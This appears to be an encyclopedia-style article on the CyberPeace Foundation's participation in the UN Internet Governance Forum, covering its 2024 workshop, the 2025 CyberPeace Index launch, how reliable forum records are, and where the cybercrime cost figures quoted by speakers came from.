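# The CyberPeace Foundation in the Internet Governance Forum and other multistakeholder processes

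## The foundation, the forums and the records they leave

The CyberPeace Foundation, which often goes by CyberPeace, is an Indian non-profit that works on online safety, cybercrime and the misuse of artificial intelligence. It runs training and awareness programmes, mostly in India. It also organises panels and submits statements in multistakeholder processes, which are policy discussions open to governments, companies, civil society, engineers and academics. The best known of these is the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an open meeting on internet policy that the United Nations convenes every year.

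### The foundation

Vineet Kumar, an IT specialist from Ranchi in the eastern Indian state of Jharkhand, founded the organisation and still leads it. According to a profile in the US trade outlet MeriTalk, Kumar started a National Anti-hacking Group in 2003, at 14. A decade later, after the Stuxnet cyberweapon and the growing abuse of social media, he concluded that a small technical team could not cope and set out to recruit volunteers. MeriTalk dates the foundation to 2013, but other accounts say it began in 2005 and registered as a society in 2013. Its base has moved from Ranchi to Delhi.

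The volunteers form the Cyber Peace Corps, whose members teach schoolchildren, students and others about passwords, phishing and online abuse. The CyberPeace Foundation's website also lists police training on cybercrime against children with UNICEF, a digital literacy campaign with India's National Commission for Women and Meta, hackathons with the National Crime Records Bureau, and recommendations for a national cybersecurity strategy in 2020. In a January 2026 interview with South Asia Defence & Strategic Review (*Cyberpeace*, 2026), Kumar also mentioned research and formal recommendations on data protection, cybercrime and AI safety, along with a helpline for victims.

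These figures all come from the foundation. MeriTalk reported a little over 1,000 corps volunteers. By 2026 Kumar cited more than 230,000 "cyber first responders", the foundation's name for trained volunteers who help people in their communities deal with online harm. He included police officers, teachers and students, but did not explain how they were counted. He also said the foundation had reached more than 112 countries; the figure on its website is 130.

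Outside records confirm two of the foundation's affiliations. In August 2018 ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, certified the foundation as an At-Large Structure, a local group through which ordinary users can take part in ICANN's policy work. Babu (2018), who chaired the regional organisation for such groups, welcomed Kumar by email. In July 2026 Kumar (2026) wrote to the UN Secretary-General to commit the foundation to the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme based on ten principles of responsible conduct. The register entry, UN Global Compact's *CYBER PEACE FOUNDATION*, lists the foundation as an active participant since 2 September 2026. The letter's other claims, including partnerships with UNICEF and UNESCO and contributions to India's 2023 data protection law, are the foundation's own.

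### A different CyberPeace in Geneva

The CyberPeace Institute, a separate organisation, opened in Geneva in 2019 and focuses on the human harm cyberattacks cause, especially to hospitals, aid groups and other non-profits. Digital Watch's profile, *CyberPeace Institute*, is largely in the institute's own voice. The profile describes a volunteer programme, CyberPeace Builders, in which more than 1,300 people from companies such as Microsoft and Mastercard have given free security help to more than 450 non-profits.

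The foundation and the institute are easy to confuse because both run volunteer corps, write "CyberPeace" as one word and appear around the same UN processes. The institute contributed to the UN working groups on state behaviour in cyberspace, made a statement in the negotiations on the cybercrime convention and sent recommendations for the Global Digital Compact. Kumar lists the cybercrime convention among the platforms to which the foundation has contributed. If the organisation appears only as "CyberPeace" in a speaker list or submission, the document should therefore be checked for Kumar's name, a colleague's name or an Indian address before it is used as evidence about the foundation.

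### How the Internet Governance Forum works

The IGF grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Governments met to discuss unequal access to information technology and soon had to address the question of who runs the internet. They settled on a broad definition of internet governance, under which governments, the private sector and civil society each develop and apply "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programmes". In the Tunis Agenda, adopted in November 2005, they asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a new forum for dialogue among all these groups. The IGF first met in the autumn of 2006.

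The annual meeting had grown to 307 sessions by 2024, when it was held in Riyadh, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2024 Summary*. The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs administers the secretariat. The Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG) draws up the programme. The UN Secretary-General appoints its 40 members, half of them women, from governments, companies, civil society and the technical community.

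The forum does not negotiate texts or take binding decisions, as Chengetai Masango, who heads the secretariat, and Carol Roach, then chair of the MAG, told first-time participants in June 2025 (Digital Watch, *Newcomers Orientation Session*, 2025). They described its influence as indirect, through people who meet, compare practices and take ideas home. When a participant from Cambodia's telecommunications ministry asked what had been done "beyond talking", Masango pointed to an internet exchange point in East Africa, which cut costs by keeping regional traffic from travelling through Europe and back.

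The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Call for Session Proposals* allowed any person or group from any sector to propose a workshop, the main type of session. Other formats were open to fewer groups or served narrower purposes. Open forums, for instance, were for governments, treaty-based bodies and organisations with a global presence.

Workshops face the stiffest selection. The secretariat first removes proposals that miss the minimum criteria, such as three provisionally confirmed speakers. MAG members, who may not submit workshops themselves, then grade the rest on five points:

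- the relevance of the topic
- the quality of the content
- the policy questions
- the plan for involving people in the room and online
- the diversity of organisers, speakers and views

A proposal's score is the average of those grades. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Workshop Submission and Review Process* also allows the MAG to select a promising lower-scoring proposal if it would balance the programme.

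Organisations use "launch and award" events to present their own initiatives or publications, or to hand out prizes. Under the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2024 Call for Launches and Awards*, these events ran for 20 to 60 minutes and were webcast but not transcribed. The forum accepted 11 of 31 proposals that year, according to its *IGF 2024 Launches & Awards* list. The MAG's competitive scoring applies to workshops, and other formats go through their own reviews. The foundation used the launch format in 2025 to present its CyberPeace Index, a proposed measure of how safe and trustworthy a country's digital environment is for its citizens.

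A slot on the programme does not amount to UN endorsement in either case. The MAG grades a workshop as a plan for a discussion. It does not test whether the organiser's claims are true or whether its product works, and nobody at the forum votes on what the panel says. The forum's annual summary opens with a disclaimer that the views in it do not necessarily reflect those of the UN Secretariat. Speakers do blur the distinction between appearing at the forum and being endorsed by the UN. The index was the foundation's initiative, and the UN provided the forum and the room for its launch, but one panellist there, the Russian academic Anna Stynik, found it meaningful that the work was appearing "under the offices of the United Nations" (presumably "auspices").

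### India's forum, the Compact and the twenty-year review

More than 170 national, regional and youth forums have copied the IGF's model. India's is the India Internet Governance Forum (IIGF), in which the foundation has also taken part. The IIGF's fifth edition was scheduled for 27 and 28 November 2025 in New Delhi. The IIGF's *Call for Workshop Proposal* invited all stakeholders to apply and left a theme committee to allot the slots. The IIGF scheduled its 2026 meeting for 30 November at IIT Madras, an engineering institute in Chennai, and made "India's AI Pathway" one of three sub-themes. IIGF workshops are separate from those at the global IGF, and different people choose them.

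The Global Digital Compact is an agreement that all 193 UN member states negotiated, after consultations with outside groups, and adopted in September 2024 as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. It covers access to the internet, online safety, data and AI. On AI, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page highlights two new institutions, an international scientific panel and a global policy dialogue. Companies and civil society groups can endorse the Compact to signal support, but this gives them no say over the text. A high-level review is due in 2027. The Compact is unrelated to the similarly named UN Global Compact, which the foundation joined in 2026.

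WSIS+20 was the UN General Assembly's twenty-year review of progress towards the summit's goals. The foundation made a statement during the consultations. The review ended on 17 December 2025 with a resolution, the *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). IISD, a sustainable development think tank, reported that states adopted it by consensus. Its preamble welcomes the "many inputs" of governments, companies, civil society and others collectively. An organisation that took part can fairly say that it contributed, but to show that it changed the outcome, it would need to trace particular wording to its own submission.

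In the review, the Assembly made the IGF a permanent forum of the UN, with a continuing secretariat, and asked the Secretary-General for a proposal on sustainable funding. Until then the forum had operated under temporary mandates, the latest a ten-year extension from 2015. The Assembly also called on other UN bodies to take the forum's outcomes into account. The forum remains a place for discussion, and its permanent status gives individual sessions no new authority. The first annual meeting since the decision will open in Nairobi on 14 December 2026, according to CADE's *IGF 2026 opens call for session proposals for Nairobi meeting*.

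The resolution's AI provisions mostly build on the Compact. It welcomes the global dialogue on AI governance and asks UN agencies to look for gaps in their AI training for developing countries, including through a fellowship for government officials. The next full review of WSIS is in 2035.

### What each kind of record can show

Most of what outsiders can learn about the foundation's part in these meetings comes from documents produced for other purposes. These documents vary a lot in reliability, and the 2025 launch is a convenient way to test them because it left nearly every kind.

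An organiser writes its proposal months ahead, so the proposal is reliable evidence of what the organiser wanted to do but not of what happened. The foundation's entry in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Launches and Awards Proposals Received* named four speakers, including Genie Sugene Gan of the security company Kaspersky. The record of the session does not list Gan as a speaker, and it lists four people whom the proposal had not named. The forum's online schedule, *Ensuring Sustainable CyberPeace* (2025), carried the organiser's description of the index, so praise on a forum page may well be the organiser's own.

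Programme lists have a different weakness in that they go out of date. In early June 2025, the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Launches & Awards* list included seven accepted events but not the foundation's session. The session still took place on 27 June, so absence from such a list is weak evidence that an event never happened.

Workshop organisers at the Internet Governance Forum must file a report afterwards. Under the 2025 rules, the forum would decline a new proposal from a recent organiser who had not reported on an earlier workshop. As the forum's *IGF 2024 Reports* page shows, a report usually lists a few key takeaways, followed by calls to action. It shows what the organiser wanted people to remember, but may leave out disagreements that came up during the workshop.

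Official captions record the event more directly, showing who spoke, in what order and roughly what they said. The forum warns, with good reason, that they "should not be treated as an authoritative record". The Internet Governance Forum's captions of the launch, *Launch and Award #205 Launch of the Global CyberPeace Index* (2025), render "asymmetric threats" as "antisemitic threats" and "government and regulators" as "garment regulators". Wrong numbers are harder to spot than mistakes like these.

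Digital Watch, a digital policy observatory run by the non-profit DiploFoundation, publishes its own summaries and transcripts of many IGF sessions, often with the help of software. Its page on the launch, *#205 L&A Launch of the Global CyberPeace index* (2025), is much easier to read than the captions and corrects many of their errors. The captions give "over 50" cyberattacks a second and a world economy of $210 trillion, while Digital Watch gives 15 and $110 trillion. Only the recording could settle what the speakers said, and the figures they gave could still be wrong.

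More importantly here, the Digital Watch summary tends to exaggerate. It calls the index "groundbreaking" without attributing the word to a speaker, and reports that Stynik described it as revolutionary. In the captions of the passage it draws on, she calls the approach "important and even inspiring", which is warm but much weaker praise. The transcript is a better guide to a speaker's opinion, read against the captions where both exist.

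Transcripts of formal UN consultations are more reliable evidence. They record who spoke, for which organisation and what they requested, but they don't show whether any government acted on the request.

Announcements and press releases are at the far end. CyberPeace Foundation's *Unique Digital Trust Index Designed with Citizen Safety at the Centre* (2025), its notice of the launch, gives the time as 3:15 p.m. on 25 June, while the forum's schedule lists 11:45 a.m. on 27 June. The hours match if the notice used Indian time, but the dates are still two days apart. The slip is small, but a news agency that carried such a notice would repeat it. Indian agencies distribute paid or supplied releases alongside their own reporting, usually with a line disclaiming responsibility for the content. A release that appears on five news sites therefore still comes from one source, whoever wrote it.

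## The 2024 workshop and other panels at the UN Internet Governance Forum

The foundation ran an hour-long workshop at the IGF in Riyadh on 18 December 2024, six months before it launched the CyberPeace Index. Kumar organised it with Subi Chaturvedi, who runs public policy at the Indian advertising technology company InMobi and had earlier sat on the MAG. Kumar attended in person despite being ill, while Chaturvedi moderated by video link and at the end thanked the 23 people who had stayed online.

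### The plan and the panel

The organisers' proposal, in IGF's *WS #64 Designing Digital Future for Cyber Peace & Global Prosperity* (2024), put five policy questions:

- how policymakers can balance innovation and security
- what new cyberthreats mean for security work and peacebuilding
- how international norms and agreements can shape cyberspace and help countries cooperate over cyber conflicts
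- how different groups can strengthen their common defences and reduce the risk of cyber warfare
- how regulation can keep up with technology and still protect human rights

Kumar and Chaturvedi called the planned panel "Peace by Design". Their premise was that the design and governance of digital technology affect how much conflict there is online, so designers should consider peace from the start. They wanted to preserve the principles of openness, interoperability (systems from different makers working together) and attention to users. The term resembles "security by design", which means building protection into a product from the start. Security by design includes specific practices, such as encrypting data by default, but the proposal lists no comparable practices for peace. Judging by the transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #64 Designing Digital Future for Cyber Peace & Global Prosperity*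 (2024), nobody used the phrase "Peace by Design" in the session.

The panel changed a good deal between the proposal and the day. The organisers had proposed themselves and two others, Sally Costerton and Suresh Yadav, both of whom the proposal classed as government speakers. Yadav was an official of the Commonwealth Secretariat, according to IGF's *Launch Award Event 205 Launch of the Global CyberPeace Index* (2025). Neither speaks in the transcript. Five people from outside the proposal do:

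- Major General Pawan Anand of the United Services Institution of India, a military think tank
- Melodena Stephens, a professor at the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai
- Colonel Sanjeev Relia of the security company Athenian Tech, who also advises the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation
- Genie Sugene Gan of Kaspersky
- a risk consultant and former bank security specialist whose name appears as Jonah Klivnovic

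Chaturvedi told the audience that the panel included "intergovernmental members", but with Yadav absent, nobody spoke for a government or an intergovernmental body. This matters because speaker diversity counts in the MAG's grading. Digital Watch labels most of Klivnovic's remarks "Audience", and some of his points are attributed to the audience in its automated summary.

### Kumar's case for working from the ground up

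Kumar mainly argued that governments cannot secure cyberspace alone. Many people and small firms harmed by online crime have no way to be heard at forums like the IGF. He said the foundation collects their problems, from ransomware to child sexual abuse material, and takes them to policymakers and companies. He called this crowdsourcing and mentioned a foundation paper, *Crowdsourcing CyberPeace and CyberSecurity*.

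To put the idea into practice, Kumar wanted first responders to spot and report new kinds of crime and AI-generated misinformation. He said that the foundation would create around 8 million of them in India over the next two years. It was also working with the Commonwealth Secretariat on a plan to extend the network to other Commonwealth countries. In January 2026, a little over halfway through the two years, he gave a total of 230,000, about 3% of the target. The 8 million figure could be a transcription error, but if it is right, the foundation was far behind.

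Chaturvedi asked Kumar how governments should balance regulation and innovation. Kumar replied that two minutes were not enough to answer and turned to awareness, which he considered the biggest problem on the ground. He said that organisations keep launching campaigns that repeat one another, and that they need to use a language and a format people understand. He suggested replacing some of the slides and videos with skits and road shows. Klivnovic cited an internal study at the French bank BNP Paribas, which found that clients would spend two minutes a year hearing about cybersecurity and fraud. The finding suggests that translating the material will not be enough, though one bank's clients may be a poor guide to villagers in Jharkhand.

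Kumar also argued that prevention has to keep up with crime as it moves. Jamtara, a district in his home state, became so notorious for phishing that it inspired a Netflix series. Similar centres have appeared elsewhere in India and abroad. Some of the people who now defraud Indians work from Cambodia, including Indians whom traffickers took there to work on scams.

Kumar's most unusual proposal was a "cyber rehabilitation program" for survivors and offenders. The Cambodian case is the best argument for it, because a person whom traffickers force to run scams is both a survivor and an offender. Kumar did not make that connection, and he did not say who would run the programme, whether it would replace punishment, or how anyone would tell coerced workers from willing ones.

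### Military AI, secrecy between states and accountability

Stephens began by asking what "cyber peace" meant. If peace is the absence of war, she said, people first need to know what the war is over. She said it was over minds, hearts and resources such as chips, funding and skilled staff. She also said that designers of AI systems should allow for users' limits in technology, language and access. This was the closest the session came to explaining peace by design.

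Stephens's main worry was the military use of AI. She cited Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used to identify targets in Gaza, and said people had spent about 20 seconds on each decision to kill. At that speed, a human approves each strike but hardly has time to judge it. She feared that people in security work were becoming numb to such decisions. Relia, Klivnovic and Kumar mostly discussed how AI could help defenders as well as attackers. Stronger cyber defences would not help with Stephens's example, because Lavender was doing what its owner wanted.

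Stephens also called for common global standards and the political will to agree on them. But according to the Internet Governance Forum's report of another workshop that day, on AI security, she doubted that countries could align their cybersecurity policies in the short term, given geopolitical divisions and different views of human rights and privacy.

Relia's priority was to create channels through which governments could tell each other about cybercrime, attacks and zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. He was taking part in unofficial talks between India and a neighbour that he did not name. He had also complained that discussions of infrastructure overlook espionage. Espionage makes his proposal harder to carry out, because states that spy through undisclosed flaws have good reason to keep quiet about them. Relia accepted that trust was missing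 and recommended confidence-building measures, but gave no example.

An online participant, Pragya Tantia, then asked how the international community could respond to cyber warfare as it does to conventional war, with accountability under international law. Anand had already described the main obstacle, which is that attackers can remain anonymous. Klivnovic, the only panellist to answer, doubted the premise because he thought the international community was not doing well at holding people to account in conventional wars either. He saw no clear solution. He said that building trust was a "baby step" and that too much time was meanwhile being spent on dialogue. Chaturvedi then closed the discussion because time had run out.

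### Concrete proposals and the "SECURED" list

The most concrete ideas came from Klivnovic and Gan, who had both worked with the police from the private sector. Klivnovic said that companies send data to the authorities every quarter and never hear what happened to it. He wanted the authorities to show what enforcement the data had led to. He also wanted regulators to cut the number of reporting procedures, which could reach seven or eight a quarter. European data protection law had also prevented him from sharing details of fraudsters between a Belgian and a French entity.

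Gan cited No More Ransom as a working model. Through it, police and security companies give ransomware victims free tools to unlock their files. She said it had helped nearly 2 million victims and people had downloaded Kaspersky's tools more than 360,000 times in seven years. These are a company's figures for its own project, and she did not explain how the two totals relate.

Kumar's plan for first responders can be checked because it included a number, a deadline and a possible partner. His rehabilitation programme was only an outline. Relia was specific about what states should exchange but vague about how. The calls for trust, awareness and cooperation throughout the hour were even more general.

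Before taking questions, Chaturvedi summarised the discussion in a framework called SECURED. In her spoken version, the letters stood for strengthening global governance, empowering communities through digital inclusion, championing ethical technology development, uniting stakeholders, resilience, education and awareness, and digital transformation for sustainable growth. Digital Watch's automated summary expands the acronym differently, starting with "stakeholder engagement", so her spoken version is the one to quote. Both versions list headings that would suit almost any cybersecurity panel. Neither assigns any tasks, and both omit Klivnovic's reporting reforms and Kumar's rehabilitation programme.

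The organisers had listed Kumar as the session's rapporteur, and the takeaways on the IGF page are just as general. One presents blockchain as an opportunity for resilience, but Stephens, the only person to mention blockchain in the transcript, said that quantum computing had made it insecure. The calls to action omit rehabilitation and accountability but include "Crowdsourcing CyberPeace and Cybersecurity", which is essentially the title of the foundation's own paper.

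### Where the threat figures came from

Chaturvedi opened both the 2024 workshop and the 2025 launch with statistics about the scale of the threat but gave no sources for them. Some of these statistics can be traced to their origin.

In 2024 she said that critical infrastructure had been attacked 13 times a second in 2023, a figure also given in the proposal. The figure comes from the security company Forescout, which runs honeypots, decoy devices that attract attackers and record what they do. Forescout's *2023 Global Threat Roundup Report* (2024) counted more than 420 million attacks on these decoys in 2023, or about 13 a second. The count includes port scans, in which software checks a device for open connections, and automated password guessing. Forescout described most of the attacks as opportunistic.

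The company's press release, *At 13 Attacks Per Second, Critical Infrastructure is Under Siege*, turned this into a claim about the world's medical, power and transport equipment. The count is a sound measure of traffic to Forescout's own decoys, some of which imitate industrial devices, but it does not cover any working hospitals or power stations. It would probably rise if Forescout installed more decoys. Her 2025 figure is 15 a second in Digital Watch's version, which would at least be close to Forescout's count, and "over 50" in the captions, which has no evident source.

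The cost figures belong to a series from Cybersecurity Ventures, the publisher of Cybercrime Magazine. In 2024 Chaturvedi put the cost of cybercrime that year at $9.5 trillion and, a few minutes later, at more than $10 trillion. In June 2025 she said it had passed $10.5 trillion. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (2025) had given that number as a prediction for the whole of 2025.

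The prediction is an extrapolation. According to Cybercrime Magazine's *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026), the company compounded it upward from $3 trillion in 2015 and $6 trillion in 2021. Growth of 15% a year for four years takes the second of these to the total for 2025:

$6 trillion × 1.15⁴ ≈ $10.5 trillion

At the 2025 launch, according to the Internet Governance Forum's captions, Yadav presented the 15% growth rate as evidence that cybercrime was the fastest-growing part of the world economy. But the rate seems to be an assumption used to calculate the total, so it cannot also be evidence for that total. He also took the total as a sign of how much money criminals were making, although Cybersecurity Ventures includes lost productivity, repairs, fines and damage to reputations, which hurt victims without paying criminals. The company now forecasts a total of $12.2 trillion for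 2031, which implies much slower growth of about 2.5% a year.

The starting figure of $3 trillion is weak as well. In *Say $6 Trillion Again ... I DARE you*, Warner (2021), who writes about cybercrime, traced it to a single Microsoft blog post from January 2016. He also objected that the company had not estimated each type of loss and added them up, as a group of security economists had done. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, has also questioned the series, which had reached $8 trillion for 2023.

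A more careful estimate is far lower. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from a research organisation that studies AI policy, used surveys of victims and data on security spending. It arrived at about $500 billion a year:

| Type of cost | Estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Direct losses to individuals | $200 billion |
| Losses and response costs for businesses | $200 billion |
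| Additional spending on defence | $100 billion |

GovAI's 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so even its upper end is less than a tenth of $10.5 trillion. Cybersecurity Ventures counts more kinds of harm, which may explain part of the gap. GovAI's approach also has weaknesses. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), a technical report on the same question, calls for comparable data from more countries so that researchers rely less on scaling up Western figures by GDP, which matters for a country like India. Still, the more careful work doesn't support the trillions that Chaturvedi and Yadav quoted.

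The least well-founded figure is Chaturvedi's 2025 statement that 45% of all breaches involved AI-generated phishing and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). It has no identifiable source, and other counts from the time make it implausible. Cisoteria's *AI-Driven Social Engineering* (2025), a security company's summary of IBM's large annual study of breaches, put phishing of every kind at 16% of breaches. Unit 42, the incident response team of Palo Alto Networks, found that 36% of its cases between May 2024 and May 2025 began with social engineering, with or without AI. These numbers do not strictly rule out the 45% figure, because a breach can involve phishing without beginning with it.

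By 2026, AI-driven attacks enabled a quarter of breaches, according to KnowBe4's *One-Quarter of Breaches Are Enabled by AI-Driven Attacks*. Its details match those of IBM's 2026 study. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that the IBM study covered 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Chaturvedi was right that AI-assisted attacks deserved attention, but even a year later AI-driven attacks of all kinds enabled far fewer than 45% of breaches.

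### Other sessions

Session records confirm that the foundation organised two IGF events, Workshop 64 and the 2025 launch. The workshop transcript is not good evidence that the foundation also took part in 2012, although Kumar appears in it to recall a meeting with the IGF secretariat that year. The transcription software probably mixed up Kumar and Chaturvedi, because the passage starts abruptly in the middle of Kumar's answer and repeats phrases from Chaturvedi's next remarks, in which she thanks the secretariat and remembers her time on the MAG.

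The 2026 forum has not yet met. ITU's *CyberPeace Summit 2026* (2026) lists Kumar among the participants in a CyberPeace session at that year's WSIS Forum, a separate meeting organised by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

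## The CyberPeace Index presented at the 2025 forum

The foundation presented the CyberPeace Index on 27 June 2025, the last day of the Internet Governance Forum in Lillestrøm, near Oslo. The session was scheduled for 45 minutes. Kumar and Chaturvedi moderated, and five other speakers responded. Kumar called the event a launch, but the index did not exist yet. He showed a list of topics it would cover and a sample dashboard without real data.

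### From six areas to ten pillars

In its written proposal to the Internet Governance Forum, the foundation had described a fairly conventional measure of national cybersecurity in six areas. A government would compare itself with international best practice, find its weak points and track its score from year to year. In the foundation's example, "country X" learns that its incident response and public awareness are poor, spends money on both and sees its score rise.

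The index had ten pillars by the launch. Digital Watch's transcript includes all ten as Kumar read them out, while the CyberPeace Foundation's announcement names eight. The foundation has not explained how the two lists relate, so the matches below are approximate.

| Area in the proposal | Nearest pillar at the launch |
|---|---|
| Data privacy and cybersecurity | Cybersecurity readiness |
| Incident response | Response to cybercrime |
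| Cybercrime legislation | None by name |
| Public awareness and education | Cyber literacy and inclusion |
| Digital infrastructure | None by name |
| International cooperation | Digital peace diplomacy |
| None | User trust and safety |
| None | Misinformation and deepfakes |
| None | Responsible AI governance |
| None | Psychological (or "psychosocial") resilience |
| None | Public-private partnerships |
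| None | Cybersecurity score |

Kumar said his team had compared about ten existing indices, and that most emphasised cyber power or compliance and overlooked the safety of users. This criticism is reasonable, but it also applies to most of the new pillars in the foundation's own proposal. A country could do well in most of the six areas by passing laws and running campaigns, and its score might rise even if just as many people fell for scams. The criticism applies less well to Freedom on the Net, which Kumar also listed and in which the US organisation Freedom House rates countries on censorship, surveillance and other restrictions on users.

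The tenth pillar in the transcript, a "cybersecurity score", would overlap with the first, cybersecurity readiness. The software may have mistranscribed "CyberPeace score", since at another point it turns "CyberPeace Index" into "Cybersecurity Index". If so, the tenth item is the overall result and the index has only nine pillars.

In the proposal, the foundation also promised an "imminent" study of two existing indices. One was the Global Cybersecurity Index, in which the ITU scores countries' commitment to cybersecurity. The other was the World Cybercrime Index, which researchers compiled by asking experts where cybercriminals are based. The foundation hoped to find patterns such as widespread cybercrime in countries with comprehensive regulation. Kumar presented no such results at the launch. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because a large, well-connected country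 can have both good defences and many offenders. Many of the victims also live abroad, so the comparison would be a poor guide to how safe a country's own citizens are.

Digital Watch quotes Kumar as saying that the index "does not aim to merely rank" countries. The Internet Governance Forum's captions omit "merely", which would mean that the index does not aim to rank countries at all. Digital Watch's version fits better with the planned dashboard, which was to compare countries by score and show their results on a radar chart. Anyone could also rank the countries themselves once the foundation publishes the scores. *CyberPeace Index Unveiled At UN Forum* (2025), a release carried by FinTech BizNews, also said that the index would "assess nations" and give governments and companies a benchmark.

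How often the scores would change is also unclear. Kumar was aiming for real-time results and an "AI trust layer", which he did not explain, while the announcement describes an annual benchmark. Reviews of AI rules and surveys of psychological resilience cannot be updated every minute the way counts of attacks can.

### Measurement, weights and missing data

Stynik, who teaches at St Petersburg State University, supported the project and saw "revolutionary potential" in it, but she asked how to quantify psychological resilience, weight ten very different domains, and compare countries that publish little data. The foundation has not publicly answered any of these questions.

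A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the answers. Suppose country A scores 80 on five pillars and 40 on the other five, while country B scores 60 on all ten. The overall score is a weighted average: multiply each pillar's score by its weight, add up the results and divide by the sum of the weights. If A's strong pillars count double, for instance, its score is:

(2 × 5 × 80 + 5 × 40) ÷ 15 ≈ 66.7

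| Choice by the index's designers | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| All pillars count equally | 60 | 60 |
| A's strong pillars count double | 66.7 | 60 |
| A's weak pillars count double | 53.3 | 60 |
| A's weak pillars drop out for lack of data | 80 | 60 |
| A's weak pillars count as zero for lack of data | 40 | 60 |

Neither country changes from row to row. Equal weights are no more neutral than the others, because using them means assuming that AI governance matters exactly as much as cyber literacy. Overlap between pillars can also change the weights unintentionally. Cybersecurity counts twice if the first and tenth pillars both measure it.

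The ranking also depends on the type of average. The UN's Human Development Index uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so uneven scores lower the result. With equal weights, a geometric mean would give A 56.6 and put it behind B.

Missing data is the harder problem. Dropping pillars without data would let a government improve its score by keeping bad figures secret, while counting them as zero would punish poor countries that cannot afford to collect the figures. Stynik warned that uneven access to data could reinforce the inequalities the index was meant to address. She recommended naming the data sources clearly and supplementing national reports with surveys of citizens, run with local organisations. Such surveys would suit an index presented as putting citizens first, but they would need to ask about actual fraud and abuse as well as how safe people feel,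 since the two can differ.

An earlier project had already run into this problem. The CyberPeace Institute, a separate organisation in Geneva, worked with two partners, one of them the Hague think tank HCSS, on a method for measuring stability in cyberspace. HCSS's *Building a Cyberstability Index* says that they published a methodology and reported a lack of accessible data.

One of the indices Kumar used for comparison shows what the foundation could publish. The *EU Cybersecurity Index* (2024), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes the index's structure and invites public feedback. ENISA followed a handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, which advises designers to explain how they fill gaps in the data and choose weights, and to test how much the results depend on those choices. Getting data is easier for ENISA, which collects most of it from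 the authorities of EU member states. The foundation would have to persuade governments to cooperate or find other sources.

Existing indices could be one of those sources. Yadav, of the Commonwealth Secretariat, praised the foundation for bringing "all the relevant indices" together, and Stynik called the result a kind of "umbrella index". Kumar, however, described only a comparison with existing indices. If the foundation did combine their scores, its index would inherit their gaps and might count the same facts several times.

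Yadav also hoped that the index would guide investors, as the World Bank's *Doing Business* report once did. The bank ended that report in 2021 after finding irregularities in its data, including data on China. Governments have more reason to game a score that affects investment, or to pressure the people who calculate it.

### Open source, resilience and languages

Nicolas Caballero chairs the committee through which governments advise ICANN. Speaking as a data scientist, he praised the foundation's "choice to develop this index using open source software". He argued that this would let governments, civil society and technologists examine and improve the index together. But Kumar did not mention open source in the session, nor does the proposal, and there is no sign that the foundation has released any code.

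Publishing the indicators, raw data and weights would help outsiders more than publishing code, because a spreadsheet can calculate a weighted average. The foundation could publish all three without writing any software.

Caballero, who called the CyberPeace Index the "cyberspace index" throughout, also urged governments to use it in their national cyber strategies. This was premature because the index had no scores. He said the index could highlight disparities such as Africa's "38% internet connectivity gap". The 38% figure is probably the ITU's estimate of the share of Africans online in 2024, which would make the gap 62%.

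Edmon Chung, who heads DotAsia, the organisation behind the .asia domain, had time for three quick suggestions. He wanted the index to:

- treat digital security as resilience, because "resilience and not retaliation is about peace"
- face geopolitics, and balance people's control over their own data with national digital sovereignty
- take account of whether the internet works in many languages by design or puts English first

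The foundation has partly addressed the first suggestion. It already had a pillar for psychological resilience, and in October 2025 it described the index as a measure of "cybersecurity, digital trust, and resilience". But it has not explained how it would distinguish a resilient country from a merely well-defended one. It has not publicly responded to the second suggestion. Languages could fall under "cyber literacy and inclusion", though the foundation has not proposed an indicator for them. A simple indicator could be whether people can report a cybercrime in their own language.

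### Marlena Wisniak on AI governance

Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Nonprofit Law, a human rights organisation, congratulated the foundation but said she had not had time to review the index. Her remarks therefore reflect her views on AI governance and are not evidence of the index's quality.

Wisniak argued that algorithmic systems rarely call for new rights or a whole new approach to governance. She saw their scale and speed as new, and said these amplify existing human rights problems, especially for marginalised groups and the "global majority", roughly the people of Africa, Asia and Latin America. She wanted policymakers to concentrate on "real-world harm today", and called concerns about AI misalignment and existential risks such as human extinction "arguably overblown". Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended.

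She gave several examples of present harm. Money, chips, computing power and skills are concentrated in a few places, mainly in the global north. "Ghost" workers elsewhere label the data and moderate content. Models perform worse in languages with little training data, and efforts to remove bias have had limited success. Some developers support governments with authoritarian practices. She was more hopeful about community projects that build datasets in Indian languages, Arabic and Quechua. She said their smaller models did about as well as the big companies' models on tasks such as translation.

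These problems deserve attention, but they are not evidence for or against misalignment. To show that the concern is overblown, Wisniak would have had to argue that serious misalignment is unlikely or that working on it takes resources away from present harms, and she did neither in the few minutes she had.

The two subjects also overlap more than she suggested. One of her complaints was that reinforcement learning from human feedback happens mostly in Silicon Valley and excludes the global majority. In this technique, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. Developers use it to align their models, so her complaint is partly about alignment, and in particular about whose preferences the models learn.

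Wisniak asked whether the index covered ghost labour. Kumar did not answer, and the foundation's later descriptions of the index do not mention such labour. National scores are poorly suited to the problem, because it is not obvious which country should lose points if a Californian company relies on content moderators in Kenya. The pillar on responsible AI governance has a similar weakness, because a country can have good AI rules and still depend on foreign models that handle its languages badly.

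Kumar cut Wisniak short because time was running out. The session ended without audience questions, and he promised to continue the discussion offline.

### What has happened since the launch

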